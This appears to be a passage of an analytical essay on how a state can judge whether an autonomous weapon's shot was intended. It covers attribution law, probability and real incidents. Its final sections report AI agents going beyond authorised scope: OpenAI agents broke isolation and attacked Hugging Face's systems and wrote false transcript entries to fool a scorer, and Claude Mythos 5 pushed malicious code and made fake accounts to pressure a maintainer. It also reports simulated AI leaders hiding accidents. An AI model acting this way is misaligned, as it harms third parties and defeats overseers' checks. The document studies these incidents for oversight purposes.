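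They should also allow for a bias that Jervis described. According to Snyder, people tend to overestimate how much an opponent intends the harm it causes, and to underestimate how much it is reacting to their own actions. An analyst who starts at 0.6 might do well to consider whether the act was a reaction to what the cutter did that morning.

A tribunal then finds that the shot was an act of State A. To decide how far this should change their estimate that State A ordered the shot, the analysts calculate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if State A ordered the shot divided by its probability if State A did not. A ratio above 1 should raise their estimate, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. Here the navy ran the boat, so the tribunal was certain to attribute the shot to State A either way. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and their estimate stays at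 0.4.

Now suppose that State A offers to hand over the boat's logs and pay for the damage. The analysts think it would do this with probability 0.2 if it had ordered the shot and 0.7 if it had not. In 100 incidents like this one, State A would have ordered the shot in 40 and made the offer in 8 of those. It would also have made the offer in 42 of the other 60. State A ordered the shot in 8 of the 50 incidents with an offer, so the estimated probability that it ordered this one falls to 0.16.

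The absence of an offer is also evidence. State A would stay silent in 32 of the incidents in which it ordered the shot and in 18 of the others, so silence would raise the estimate to 0.64. This large increase could be unfair to a navy that refused only to protect its secrets. If the analysts think such refusals are common, they should lower the 0.7, and silence would then raise the estimate by less.

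A skilled deceiver would know all this. If a guilty State A would make the offer with probability 0.6, there are 24 guilty offers for every 42 innocent ones, and State B's estimate that State A is guilty is about 0.36 after an offer. State B then learns almost nothing from the same offer. The offer's value as evidence depends on how a guilty state would have behaved, which State B has to guess.

### When only an innocent state would make the offer

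State B could rely on the offer completely if a guilty state would never make it. Sterbenz and Trager's general condition for threats is that a bluffer must lose so much by sending the signal that it would rather not send it, even if it would be believed. For reassurance, an innocent state must lose less by making the offer than it gains from being believed, and a guilty state must lose more than it gains.

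To see what this requires, suppose, again with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10 points to State A, guilty or innocent, because it avoids retaliation. State A loses 5 points in money and exposed secrets by making the offer, so an innocent State A gains a net 5 points.

A guilty State A also risks investigators finding the order to fire in the logs. If they do, State A loses the 10 points and another 15 for having lied. When the risk of discovery is 10%, a guilty state still expects to gain 2.5 points by bluffing. At 20% it breaks even, and above that it does better by staying silent.

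A payment alone would not distinguish the guilty state from the innocent one, because it costs both the same amount. It does help when combined with the logs. At a 10% risk of discovery, an extra payment of 3 points would make the guilty state expect to lose by making the offer, while the innocent state would still come out 2 points ahead. If State A can edit the logs without anyone noticing, the risk of discovery falls to zero, and any payment large enough to deter the guilty state would also deter the innocent one.

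An adversary can infer State A's intent from the logs it shares and the compensation it offers, not from the legal finding. Legal responsibility can make the offer weaker evidence that State A did not intend the act. If State A will have to pay anyway, it gives up less by offering payment early, even if it did intend the act.

### What the other findings reveal

A finding that State A instructed a contractor to fire would be the most informative. It would show that someone with authority wanted a shot fired, though perhaps not that the government did. But State B would need to read the tribunal's reasoning as well as the result. If the tribunal found that State A had ordered only the shadowing and that the shot was incidental to it, State A could be responsible without having wanted anyone to shoot.

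A finding of effective control is weaker evidence of intent. It shows that State A was running the operation and could have stopped it, which makes an unwanted shot less likely when there was time to intervene. If an officer watched the gun turn for a full minute and did nothing, the adversary has reason to suspect that the shot was intended. But a state can have effective control even when an outsider disobeys its instruction, so the finding is compatible with an accident.

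A finding of no effective control is just as hard to interpret. State A may have had nothing to do with the voyage, or it may have wanted the shot and deliberately avoided supervising it. If State A hid its intent well, the tribunal will see much the same evidence in either case.

A tribunal seldom needs to decide whether the boat exceeded its authority, because the legal result is the same either way. Judges can therefore leave open whether an order was sincere. If they did examine it and found that State A had seriously tried to prevent any firing, that would be real evidence against a deliberate shot, though the evidence would come from their investigation rather than from the rule.

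When State A adopts the shot as its own, State B learns how State A regards the shot now. Adoption proves little about what State A wanted when the shot was fired, because a state may adopt conduct it had opposed. It may be better evidence of what will happen next, because a president who proudly claims a shot that nobody ordered shows every naval officer that similar accidents are welcome.

A state's lack of diligence can reflect either negligence or intent. A harbourmaster who let an armed boat leave may have been careless, or may have been following orders from the capital. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania's knowledge of the mines did not show who had laid them or why. State B should become more suspicious if State A failed to take an easy and obvious precaution, and if the officials responsible usually take it.

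A judgment that State A had broken a rule that requires intent, such as the ban on intervention, would be strong evidence of State A's intent. But State B would first have to prove that intent, so the judgment would mostly confirm what it already believed. The judgment would be more useful to other governments, which have not seen State B's intelligence and have less reason to trust it.

State B would also learn little from losing. Suppose a cautious tribunal would find intent in 12 of the 40 incidents in which State A ordered the shot, and wrongly in 3 of the other 60. A finding of intent would raise State B's estimate of the probability that State A ordered the shot from 0.4 to 0.8, but a failure to find intent would lower it only to about 0.33. Judges who require strong proof will fail to find intent in many cases where it existed, so State B should not treat a loss as a finding that State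 A did not order the shot.

### How the rules affect the evidence

State A knows the rules before it sends the boat, so it can put an order not to fire on record while letting the crew understand that nobody will object if they fire.

For the navy's boat, the order doesn't affect attribution, so attribution gives State A no legal reason to invent one, though it may still want one to show State B. For the contractor's boat, a forbidden shot may not count as State A's act, so State A's lawyers have good reason to ban firing in every contract. The ban then becomes routine, so finding it in a particular contract is weak evidence of what the navy wanted.

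A state that avoids effective control for legal reasons also leaves behind fewer orders and recordings, and so less evidence of any intent it had. State A can hardly manipulate the finding that its own navy ran the boat, because that finding does not depend on what anyone wanted. The optimistic official's argument therefore fails as stated, though the rules might be useful to State B in other ways.

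### How the rules could still help

The best argument for the rules concerns State A's incentives before the patrol. If the state will be held responsible for what its boat does, it has reason to test the software, keep a sailor near the stop button and perhaps leave the gun ashore. Deeks makes the related point that knowing who would be responsible for a system's mistakes might affect whether and how states use it.

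Fewer accidents would be good for everyone, but they would also make each remaining shot look more deliberate. If State A halved the rate of accidental shots and the rate of ordered ones stayed the same, State B's initial estimate of the probability that any particular shot was ordered should rise from 0.4 to about 0.57. State A would therefore be wise to publicise its failures as well as its precautions, though no navy is likely to want to.

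Deeks also suggests that if states roughly agree in advance on who is responsible when a defensive AI system goes wrong, victims may react more predictably and fewer accidents may escalate into war. State B would not need to discover anyone's intentions, because its officials would know what they were entitled to claim, State A's officials would expect the claim, and both could follow a procedure while tempers cooled.

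That seems the most plausible way for the law to help, because it gives State B something to do other than guess. It is still a prediction, and Deeks stresses how little state practice there is. Predictability would also depend on State A answering the claim. If State B asks for compensation and hears nothing for six months, it may become less patient than if it had never asked.

### A boat that might fire

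The case for restraint assumes that State A wants to avoid accidents. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) explains why it might not.

A threat to start a disastrous war is hard to believe, because the state making it would suffer too. But a state can threaten brinkmanship, which Schelling defines as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", one that the state does not completely control. He imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that might set off a total war on any given day and that nobody can stop until the enemy complies. The enemy has to believe that the wheel could start a war, but not that anyone would choose to start one.

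An unreliable patrol boat could serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. If the one-in-forty risk from the trials applied to each patrol, the chance of at least one shot would be about 22% over ten patrols and slightly more than even over 28. After any shot, State A could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it, even if somebody had chosen the boat because it might fire.

In this case, State A would have intended the risk but left the shot itself to chance, so neither "deliberate" nor "accidental" describes it well. State B's analysts should treat this as a separate explanation, because a likelihood ratio that compares only an ordered shot with an innocent accident would leave it out. Evidence for it would include a decision to leave a known fault unfixed, or a trial report that reached State B's newspapers, since the threat works only if State B knows about the risk.

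Schelling also observed that such a threat can exist whether or not anyone realises it. Suppose State A's boats are erratic only because its navy is careless. To State B's cutter crews, this looks the same as brinkmanship, so State B may stop sending cutters even though State A's navy has not noticed that it is intimidating anyone.

Legal responsibility makes this tactic more expensive, which should discourage some states but could also make the tactic more convincing. A government that keeps sending the boats, knowing it must pay for every shot, shows how much it cares about those waters, much as it would by sinking costs in Fearon's sense. State B was trying to find out what State A wants, but whether the rules restrain State A or help it look determined depends largely on the answer.

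### The value of deniability

State A might instead want the cutter hit without a fight over it. Yoder observes that a state with hostile aims that is trying to look harmless has an incentive to present its hostile acts as being about something that matters little to the other side. State A could say that the boat was guarding fishing grounds and had nothing to do with the island that both countries claim. If the boat is autonomous, State A could tell an even better story by saying that the act had no motive at all.

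State A cannot use this story to escape responsibility for its own navy's boat. But it can accept responsibility, pay for the repairs, and still deny intent by blaming the software. A rich state might think frightening off a rival's coastguard is worth that money. With the contractor's boat, State A may be able to deny both intent and responsibility, and avoid paying for the repairs.

State B may go along with this. A government that doesn't want a war can find a doubtful accident easier to explain to its voters than an attack it is too weak to retaliate against. State A might count on that. Both governments could then publicly accept a story that neither believes, and an outside observer would learn nothing when State B stopped complaining.

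State A's denials become less believable with each "accident". Suppose a further "accident" is twice as likely if State A has a policy of ordering such shots as if it has none. State B's estimate of the probability that such a policy exists would then rise from 0.4 to 0.57 after one more shot and 0.73 after two. This assumes that each shot is independent evidence, which may not be true, because one uncorrected fault can cause a series of real accidents. State B can reduce that doubt by reporting the fault to State A and seeing whether it takes the boats out of service.

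### What State B may do without knowing

Most of State B's lawful responses do not depend on proof of intent. It can protest and demand reparation as soon as it can show that State A is responsible for a breach. On suspicion alone, it can take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as cancelling a state visit. The International Law Commission (2001) calls such steps retorsion, and its examples include limiting diplomatic contacts, withdrawing voluntary aid and imposing some kinds of embargo.

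Because countermeasures would otherwise be unlawful, State B may take them only in response to a wrongful act by State A. State B need not prove that State A intended the harm unless the rule State A broke requires intent. In the case of the private firm's boat, the wrongful act would be State A's lack of diligence, not the shot.

The Commission set conditions on countermeasures. State B must first demand that State A meet its obligations and must offer to negotiate. It may not use force. It may suspend only obligations it owes to State A, and its measures must be proportionate, temporary and as far as possible reversible. The Commission thought a measure more likely to be proportionate if it concerned the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one. Suspending an agreement on maritime patrols would therefore be easier to defend than freezing State A's bank accounts. Whether State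 B's allies may join in is controversial.

State B may take countermeasures only to make State A comply, not to punish it, however sure State B is that somebody gave the order. Since the shot was over at once, reparation may be all that State B can still demand. The Commission considered it highly unlikely that an injured state could properly take countermeasures merely because it had no apology or other symbolic satisfaction, if the responsible state had stopped and offered compensation.

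This gives State A a second reason to offer money. Payment may reassure State B, and it also removes most of the legal basis for countermeasures. A guilty State A benefits from that as much as an innocent one, so more guilty states will make the offer. In the numerical example, this would raise the probability of a deceptive offer from 0.2 towards 0.6. The law thus encourages State A to pay, which is good for the cutter's owners but makes payment less useful as evidence of State A's intent.

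Even if the shot counts as an armed attack, State B may use force in self-defense only if force is necessary. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini 2026) frames the test as whether the victim has any reasonably available alternative to armed force. The answer depends heavily on whether another shot is coming. Deeks similarly concludes, in the poisoned drones scenario, that a victim that believes the other state's account of the sabotage should consider a forcible response unnecessary.

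State B can therefore suspend the patrol agreement without deciding whether State A ordered the shot. But if it is considering sending warships, it has to judge State A's intentions, probably within days, and the rules on attribution are of very little use for that.

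## How governments and test subjects have read accidents

Governments have previously had to judge a rival's intentions within days, as State B must after the shot. Researchers have also put similar questions to officials, ordinary citizens and AI models. In most of the real incidents, people chose the target or the route, so those incidents are better evidence of how governments treat a claim of accident than of how they would treat an autonomous weapon.

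### A missile from India

On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force fired a BrahMos, a cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, into Pakistan. It flew about 200 km from Sirsa, in northern India, and came down near Mian Channu in Pakistan's Punjab province, according to Janes' *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*. It damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody.

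India gave no public explanation for two days. On 11 March, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), its defence ministry announced that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had fired the missile by accident. The ministry called the incident "deeply regrettable", expressed relief that nobody had died and announced a high-level inquiry. In its four-sentence statement, it did not offer Pakistan compensation, flight data or a part in the inquiry.

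Pakistan did not retaliate. It summoned India's chargé d'affaires to protest, according to the Daily Times. It also wanted to know what safety mechanisms India had against accidental launches, Aaj News reported in *India sacks three officers for accidentally launching missile into Pakistan in March*. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which India did not accept.

In August the Indian air force dismissed three officers and gave a different cause for the launch. Its inquiry had found that the officers' departure from standard operating procedures led to it, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). Yousaf (2022) reported in *India fires three officers over missile fiasco* that India formally concluded the inquiry with that announcement.

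By either explanation the launch was an accident, but it was still India's act under Articles 4 and 7. A malfunction might have given India a force majeure argument, but that argument became much weaker once India blamed its own staff. Neither government seems to have pressed the legal question very far, perhaps because the damage was slight and India had admitted in its first statement that the missile was its own.

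India's two accounts are hard to weigh as evidence of intent. The first was at best incomplete, which hurts India's credibility. But the second embarrassed India by admitting that officers had mishandled such a missile, and a government with something to hide would have had good reason to keep to its original story. The dismissals don't prove much by themselves, because a state that had ordered the launch could also have dismissed three officers to hide it. The best evidence was probably the result, since a single missile hitting a wall is about what you would expect from a mistake. It is difficult to see what India could have gained by launching it on purpose, unless it wanted to test Pakistan's air defences.

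Pakistan had reason to avoid a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour whether or not it believed India, so its restraint doesn't show that it did. Luck also helped, since the missile could have hit a crowded house or arrived in February 2019, when the two air forces were fighting over Kashmir. Incidents that end calmly are also easier to study, because both governments can keep discussing them as accidents. If a mistake starts a war, each side has a strong reason to insist afterwards that the other acted deliberately.

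### Russian drones over Poland

Early on 10 September 2025, Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Poland shot some down with help from its NATO allies, the first time this had happened since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Moscow called the accusations "groundless" and said it had not planned to attack any targets in Poland.

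Donald Trump, the president of Poland's most powerful ally, told reporters on 11 September that the Russian drone incursion into Poland "could have been a mistake", but that he was unhappy about it regardless (The Kyiv Independent, *Trump says Russian drone incursion 'could have been a mistake'*, 2025). Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, contradicted him the next day, saying that Poland would also have liked it to be a mistake, "But it wasn't. And we know it" (Reuters, *Poland says Russian drone attack was 'no mistake' after Trump comments*, 2025). Poland called the incursions "a deliberate Russian attack" (The New Arab, *Polish PM Tusk contradicts Trump, says Russian drone incursions not a mistake*, 2025).

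Russia's denial that it planned to hit targets across the border could be true even if someone ordered the drones to cross. A state can send drones across a border to see how the defenders react without planning to hit anything there.

Polish officials had a reason to be certain that the Russian drones had not entered by mistake. The German news agency dpa reported that at least one drone had been heading for the airport in Rzeszów, a distribution centre for military aid to Ukraine. Military officials citing NATO sources thought this made an accident unlikely, according to Radio Moldova's *Polish officials deny Russian drones entered by mistake* (2025).

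How much this proves depends on details the public did not have. A drone whose guidance has failed still flies in some direction, so one track towards an important airport could be a coincidence. Several drones on similar tracks would be much harder to explain as coincidence, unless a single cause, such as jamming, had pushed them all off course.

Each leader also had reasons to prefer his own reading. If Russia had attacked deliberately, Poland could ask its allies for a firm response, and the United States would have come under pressure to provide one while Trump was trying to broker peace talks. An outsider could therefore learn only a little from how confident each man sounded, although these motives don't make either of them wrong.

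A legal finding would not have settled the disagreement between Tusk and Trump. Neither leader questioned that the drones were Russian, and a violation of sovereignty does not depend on intent. They could have agreed that Russia had broken the law and still disagreed about what it would do next.

### An underwater drone in Chinese hands

In December 2016, the crew of a Chinese navy submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took a US Navy underwater glider from the South China Sea, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The glider had been sent to collect oceanographic data and had just completed a pre-programmed route. At the time, the survey ship USNS *Bowditch* was trying to recover it about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines.

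The Pentagon demanded the glider back the next day. China said the glider had been a "hazard to navigation", according to CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*. Reuters reported in *China returns underwater drone, US condemns ‘unlawful’ seizure* that a Chinese vessel handed the glider to an American destroyer four days after the seizure, following what China described as friendly talks.

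Law played a larger part in this case than in the other two. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016) called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", a term for state ships over which other states have no authority. The United States could therefore demand the glider back without first deciding whether the crew had acted alone or Beijing had sent a message.

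Many people suspected that China took the glider to send a message. PBS's *China returns U.S. underwater drone seized South China Sea* noted that Trump, then president-elect, had angered China's leaders by saying he might reconsider American policy on Taiwan. China's explanation that the glider was a hazard to shipping is also less convincing because the glider was about to leave the water when the Chinese boat took it. The glider's return is weaker evidence of motive, since neither a navy worried about shipping nor a government that had already made its point would have had a reason to keep it.

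CNA, an American research organisation that studies naval affairs, uses the incident to show that states lack shared rules for uncrewed systems and can therefore cross each other's limits without realising it. It also observes that there is less pressure to retaliate when nobody is hurt. This is consistent with a later incident described in War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near a US Air Force drone over the Black Sea, then struck and destroyed it. The United States did not respond with force. Neither case offers State B much reassurance, because the patrol boat wounded two of State B's sailors.

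### When the machine picked the target

The Patriot, an American air-defence system that can identify and engage targets largely by itself, is a closer match to the patrol boat's software. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter for incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, notes that the army trained operators to trust the software when threats arrived too fast for humans to react.

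*Machine Failing* (2024), which also covers the *Vincennes*, traces the Patriot's malfunction to the development process. The soldiers who would use the system had too little contact with the contractors who wrote its software. A better organisational culture in the army would not have prevented the error. An investigator would therefore have to look for the decisions that led to these deaths years before the war.

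Britain had no reason to suspect that the United States wanted to shoot down the Tornado, mostly because the two countries were allies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if a shot was deliberate as if it was not. An ally that starts with a probability of 0.001 that the shot was deliberate will end at about 0.01 and still believe it was an accident. State B, starting at 0.4, will end at about 0.87. The Patriot cases are therefore good evidence of how such systems fail, but almost no evidence of how a rival would react to the failure.

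There seems to be no public case yet in which a state's weapon chose a target by itself, hit a rival state and left the two governments arguing about intent. The incidents of 2026 also fall short of this. The agent in Australia's Medicare portal found its own way in, but it belonged to a company. Common Dreams reported concerns about a lack of human oversight in the war against Iran, where the United States and Israel used AI to select bombing targets much faster than people can. But software that proposes targets to officers differs from a boat that fires by itself. The same outlet covered a US senator's apology for a strike on an Iranian school, but a senator's apology is not a government's account of what went wrong.

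### Autonomy settings as signals

Researchers have therefore had to stage such incidents. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes an early attempt. In this wargame, players representing states fought a conventional conflict using AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

The players also changed how much freedom their systems had in order to signal resolve and commitment. This is much like Schelling's brinkmanship, since a player who gives a machine more freedom also gives up some control over what happens next. Such signals make it harder to claim an accident later. If State A has switched its boats to a more autonomous setting as a warning, State B will naturally see the next shot as part of that warning, even if it was a software error.

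RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If State B's cutter slows and turns away after a warning, a sailor would probably recognise that it is trying to de-escalate, but the boat's software might register only a change of speed.

RAND called its study exploratory, and the players in the wargame did not use anything like today's AI models. A single wargame can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it would happen. Little evidence has come from real militaries so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the evidence on how militaries will bring recent AI into their nuclear systems as "nascent" at best.

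### Why experts would punish a machine's accident

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* reports that security experts may be less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as an accidental shoot-down, than after an error by an AI-directed system. One would expect the opposite, because a machine has no hostile motive.

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments on US national security experts. In one comparison, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts considered the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

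The scenario presented both events as accidents, so the difference does not show that experts think machine accidents are more likely to be deliberate. The explanation that Just Security quotes is a wish to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". On that account, the experts held the rival responsible for deciding to use the weapon, much as Gaeta and others treat the decision to deploy as the state's conduct.

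If State A convinces State B that the software fired by itself, State B may think it less likely that anyone wanted the shot but still become angrier. State A might therefore be tempted to blame a sailor. India's final account of the BrahMos launch blamed three officers, whom it could dismiss, which it could not have done with a missile. India may have had no such motive, but another government could notice the advantage, so State B should be a little suspicious if State A very quickly blames a careless operator.

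Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found an opposite effect, with experts less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the intelligence. Christopher Whyte found something similar in two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. The simulations compared no AI, AI as an adviser and AI with the authority to decide. When AI was in charge across several areas, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence, according to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in ordinary crises.

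These results are compatible if people's reactions depend on whose AI it is. People may distrust an unfamiliar system on their own side, which slows them down, and resent one on the other side, which makes them want to retaliate. Both effects could occur in State B if its analysts use AI to study the video of the shot. Nobody appears to have measured which would be stronger.

Survey respondents also don't face the consequences of their answers. An expert who chooses retaliation does not have to explain further casualties to the sailors' families. The answers are good evidence of what experts think a rival deserves, but weaker evidence of what they would advise a prime minister to do in a real crisis.

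### Blame at home

Other experiments have measured how people divide blame between a machine and the person using it. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. In the scenarios, a drone killed civilians by mistake, and the researchers varied how much the drone did by itself. People blamed the military operator less when the drone was more autonomous.

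*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found a similar shift outside the military. In its first study, 50 participants read one story about a harmful outcome involving a person and an AI system. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78, compared with 45 for the person. They also considered the AI the main cause (80 against 42) and better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38). Because all of them read the same story, the study cannot separate the effect of the AI's autonomy from that of the other details.

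Researchers have found the same harshness when comparing accidents caused by machines with those caused by humans. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes experiments in which participants judged events caused by either a human or a machine, such as an excavator digging up a grave. They forgave machines less for accidents, especially those that caused physical harm.

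State B cannot determine from this evidence whether someone ordered the shot. The evidence does suggest that the two countries could react very differently to the same explanation. State A's voters may accept that the software was at fault and blame the operator less, while State B's officials still hold State A responsible for trusting the software.

When people have beliefs about intent, those beliefs affect public opinion. Roblin ran six survey experiments, two on nationally representative samples, that described civilian deaths as accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Support for using force fell as the description moved from accidental toward intentional, according to Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon*. Roblin studied how a public judges its own side's violence, so the result bears more on State A's voters than on State B's.

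Roblin also told the respondents which deaths were accidental. State B must decide for itself whether the shot was an accident before it can react to it as one. Experiments that begin with an agreed accident don't test that judgment, which is the hardest part.

Most of these studies also rely on American respondents. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. That similarity is mildly encouraging for generalising from American samples, though the survey measured support for the weapons, not the wish to retaliate after one goes wrong.

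### Accidents that no player admitted

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to State B's problem, though its players were AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, since superseded by stronger models, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match it. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. Only the affected player knew about the replacement, so the rival had to work out the reason for the action it saw.

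There were 46 such accidents across 18 of the games. The simulation prompted the players to consider telling their rivals about them, but none did. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent's immediate signals were unreliable, but attributed this to a tendency to escalate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. It is close to the bias Jervis described in governments.

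In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Its rival could not see that GPT-5.2 had chosen the lesser step.

Payne may judge the models a little too harshly, however. By a rough calculation from his figures, accidents affected about 7% of the players' moves, while players went well beyond their announced intentions in about 16%. Even if the 16% includes every accident, more than half of those moves were deliberate, so a rival who always assumed intent would have been right more often than not. The models' error was to give so little weight to the possibility of an accident, particularly before answering with nuclear weapons.

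Other critics object to the design. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the simulated accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Real failures can also stop a missile from launching or make a boat turn back, and a rival who had seen a few of those might be more willing to believe that an aggressive act was an accident. In War on the Rocks, another team reported its own games, in which the models had no specified goals and could propose any move. The team suggested that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them rather than their own disposition, but it had only a few runs and could not tell which of its changes mattered.

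It is also unclear how well AI models stand in for human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Human leaders might therefore be quicker to suspect an accident, or at least slower to act on the assumption that it was deliberate.

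Human leaders might also admit an accident sooner, as India did within two days. In Payne's games, every player stayed silent after every accident, so rivals could not use silence to tell an accident from an attack. Rivals also never had to decide whether to believe an admission, as State B will have to when State A's foreign minister calls to say that the boat fired by itself.

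## Which records and agreements could make an account of intent believable

If a sailor had fired at the cutter, State A could produce his written orders and let somebody question him, but nobody could read his past thoughts or recreate the situation to see whether he would fire again. Software can leave a fuller record. State A may have the boat's instructions, a log of its actions, in some systems a running text of its reasoning, and a copy of the software that engineers can run again in the same situation. State B has to ask what each item would show and, because State A controls all of them, how easily State A could have tampered with it.

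### Instructions and action logs

An autonomous boat's mission file should contain most of what the navy told it that day, because officers can't hint to a boat, as they can to a crew, that nobody will mind a shot. A clear ban on firing in the file is therefore some evidence that the shot wasn't ordered. However, State A could write a file containing such a ban afterwards, or hand over the real file and withhold a later command. State B could also misread a genuine file, because the software learned much of its behaviour in training, which the file doesn't record.

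The action log records what happened next. If it shows no signal from shore in the ten minutes before the shot, the operator probably did not fire the gun remotely. However, the log does not show what people decided months earlier.

Logs are most useful when someone outside the deploying unit can read them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores cyber operations from 0, where no log of individual actions survives, to 1, where an outside body can review a full log. It gives Stuxnet 0.3 and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, 0.7. The scores are illustrative, and it is hard to see how anyone outside China could know what logs the Volt Typhoon operators kept.

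The same paper includes a draft treaty clause that could make logs less trustworthy. A state would escape responsibility if it proved that its system had met a high standard of human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Under existing law, a state is responsible for its own forces even when they exceed their orders. The draft clause would give State A a legal reason to set narrow limits on paper and to produce a log showing that the boat had broken them.

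State A could make later editing detectable. While the boat is at sea, it could send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its log every minute. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. The neutral body cannot read the log from the string, so State A reveals no secrets during an ordinary patrol. After a shot, State A hands over the log, and anyone can recompute the fingerprints and compare them. If each fingerprint covers the one before it, State A cannot remove an entry without detection. A guilty state would then be much more likely to be caught, which makes a disclosure believable. The method does not help if the entries were false when the boat recorded them.

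Logs also let a principal look for earlier cases. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. A navy could similarly search its patrol logs for shots that no one ordered, but State B would have to trust the navy to report what it found.

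### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can show what the system was trying to do and whether it recognised a limit, though the patrol boat's software may not produce any. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a good test of how much investigators can learn from such text.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, each limited to one practice program and one specified weakness. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, 30 to 40% of the exercises were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

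The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents had wanted to steal solutions. METR's team reached a different conclusion after six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It examined 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but much of their effort was pointless because OpenAI had never set up such a check.

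The transcripts are strong evidence that OpenAI had not asked for the attack. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). METR searched a small sample for signs that agents had understood this limit, and found no agents that considered the attack an intended part of the exercise.

Whether anyone at OpenAI knowingly ran the risk is a separate question. OpenAI requested the review and limited the dates it covered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, pointed out that the scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May. The scope also excluded the origins of the behaviour in training. In early July, after agents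 caused an outage, OpenAI paused some tests, fixed a weakness that had given agents administrator access to an internal system, and restarted on 7 July. An adversary would ask what the managers knew when they approved the restart, much as State B would ask what the commodore had read. That question was not among METR's seven agreed questions.

Another weakness of the records was that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents themselves had made. The ones METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, wrote that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A boat's log could likewise be false without anyone in State A having altered it, and State B would probably still blame State A.

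METR also needed AI to read so much material, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved after the incident, a sensible precaution that prevented METR from questioning that model and ruled out a replay.

### Running the system again

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was able to replay an incident of its own. In July 2026 it had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created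 fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The model had written that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was not yet sure how far the model believed this.

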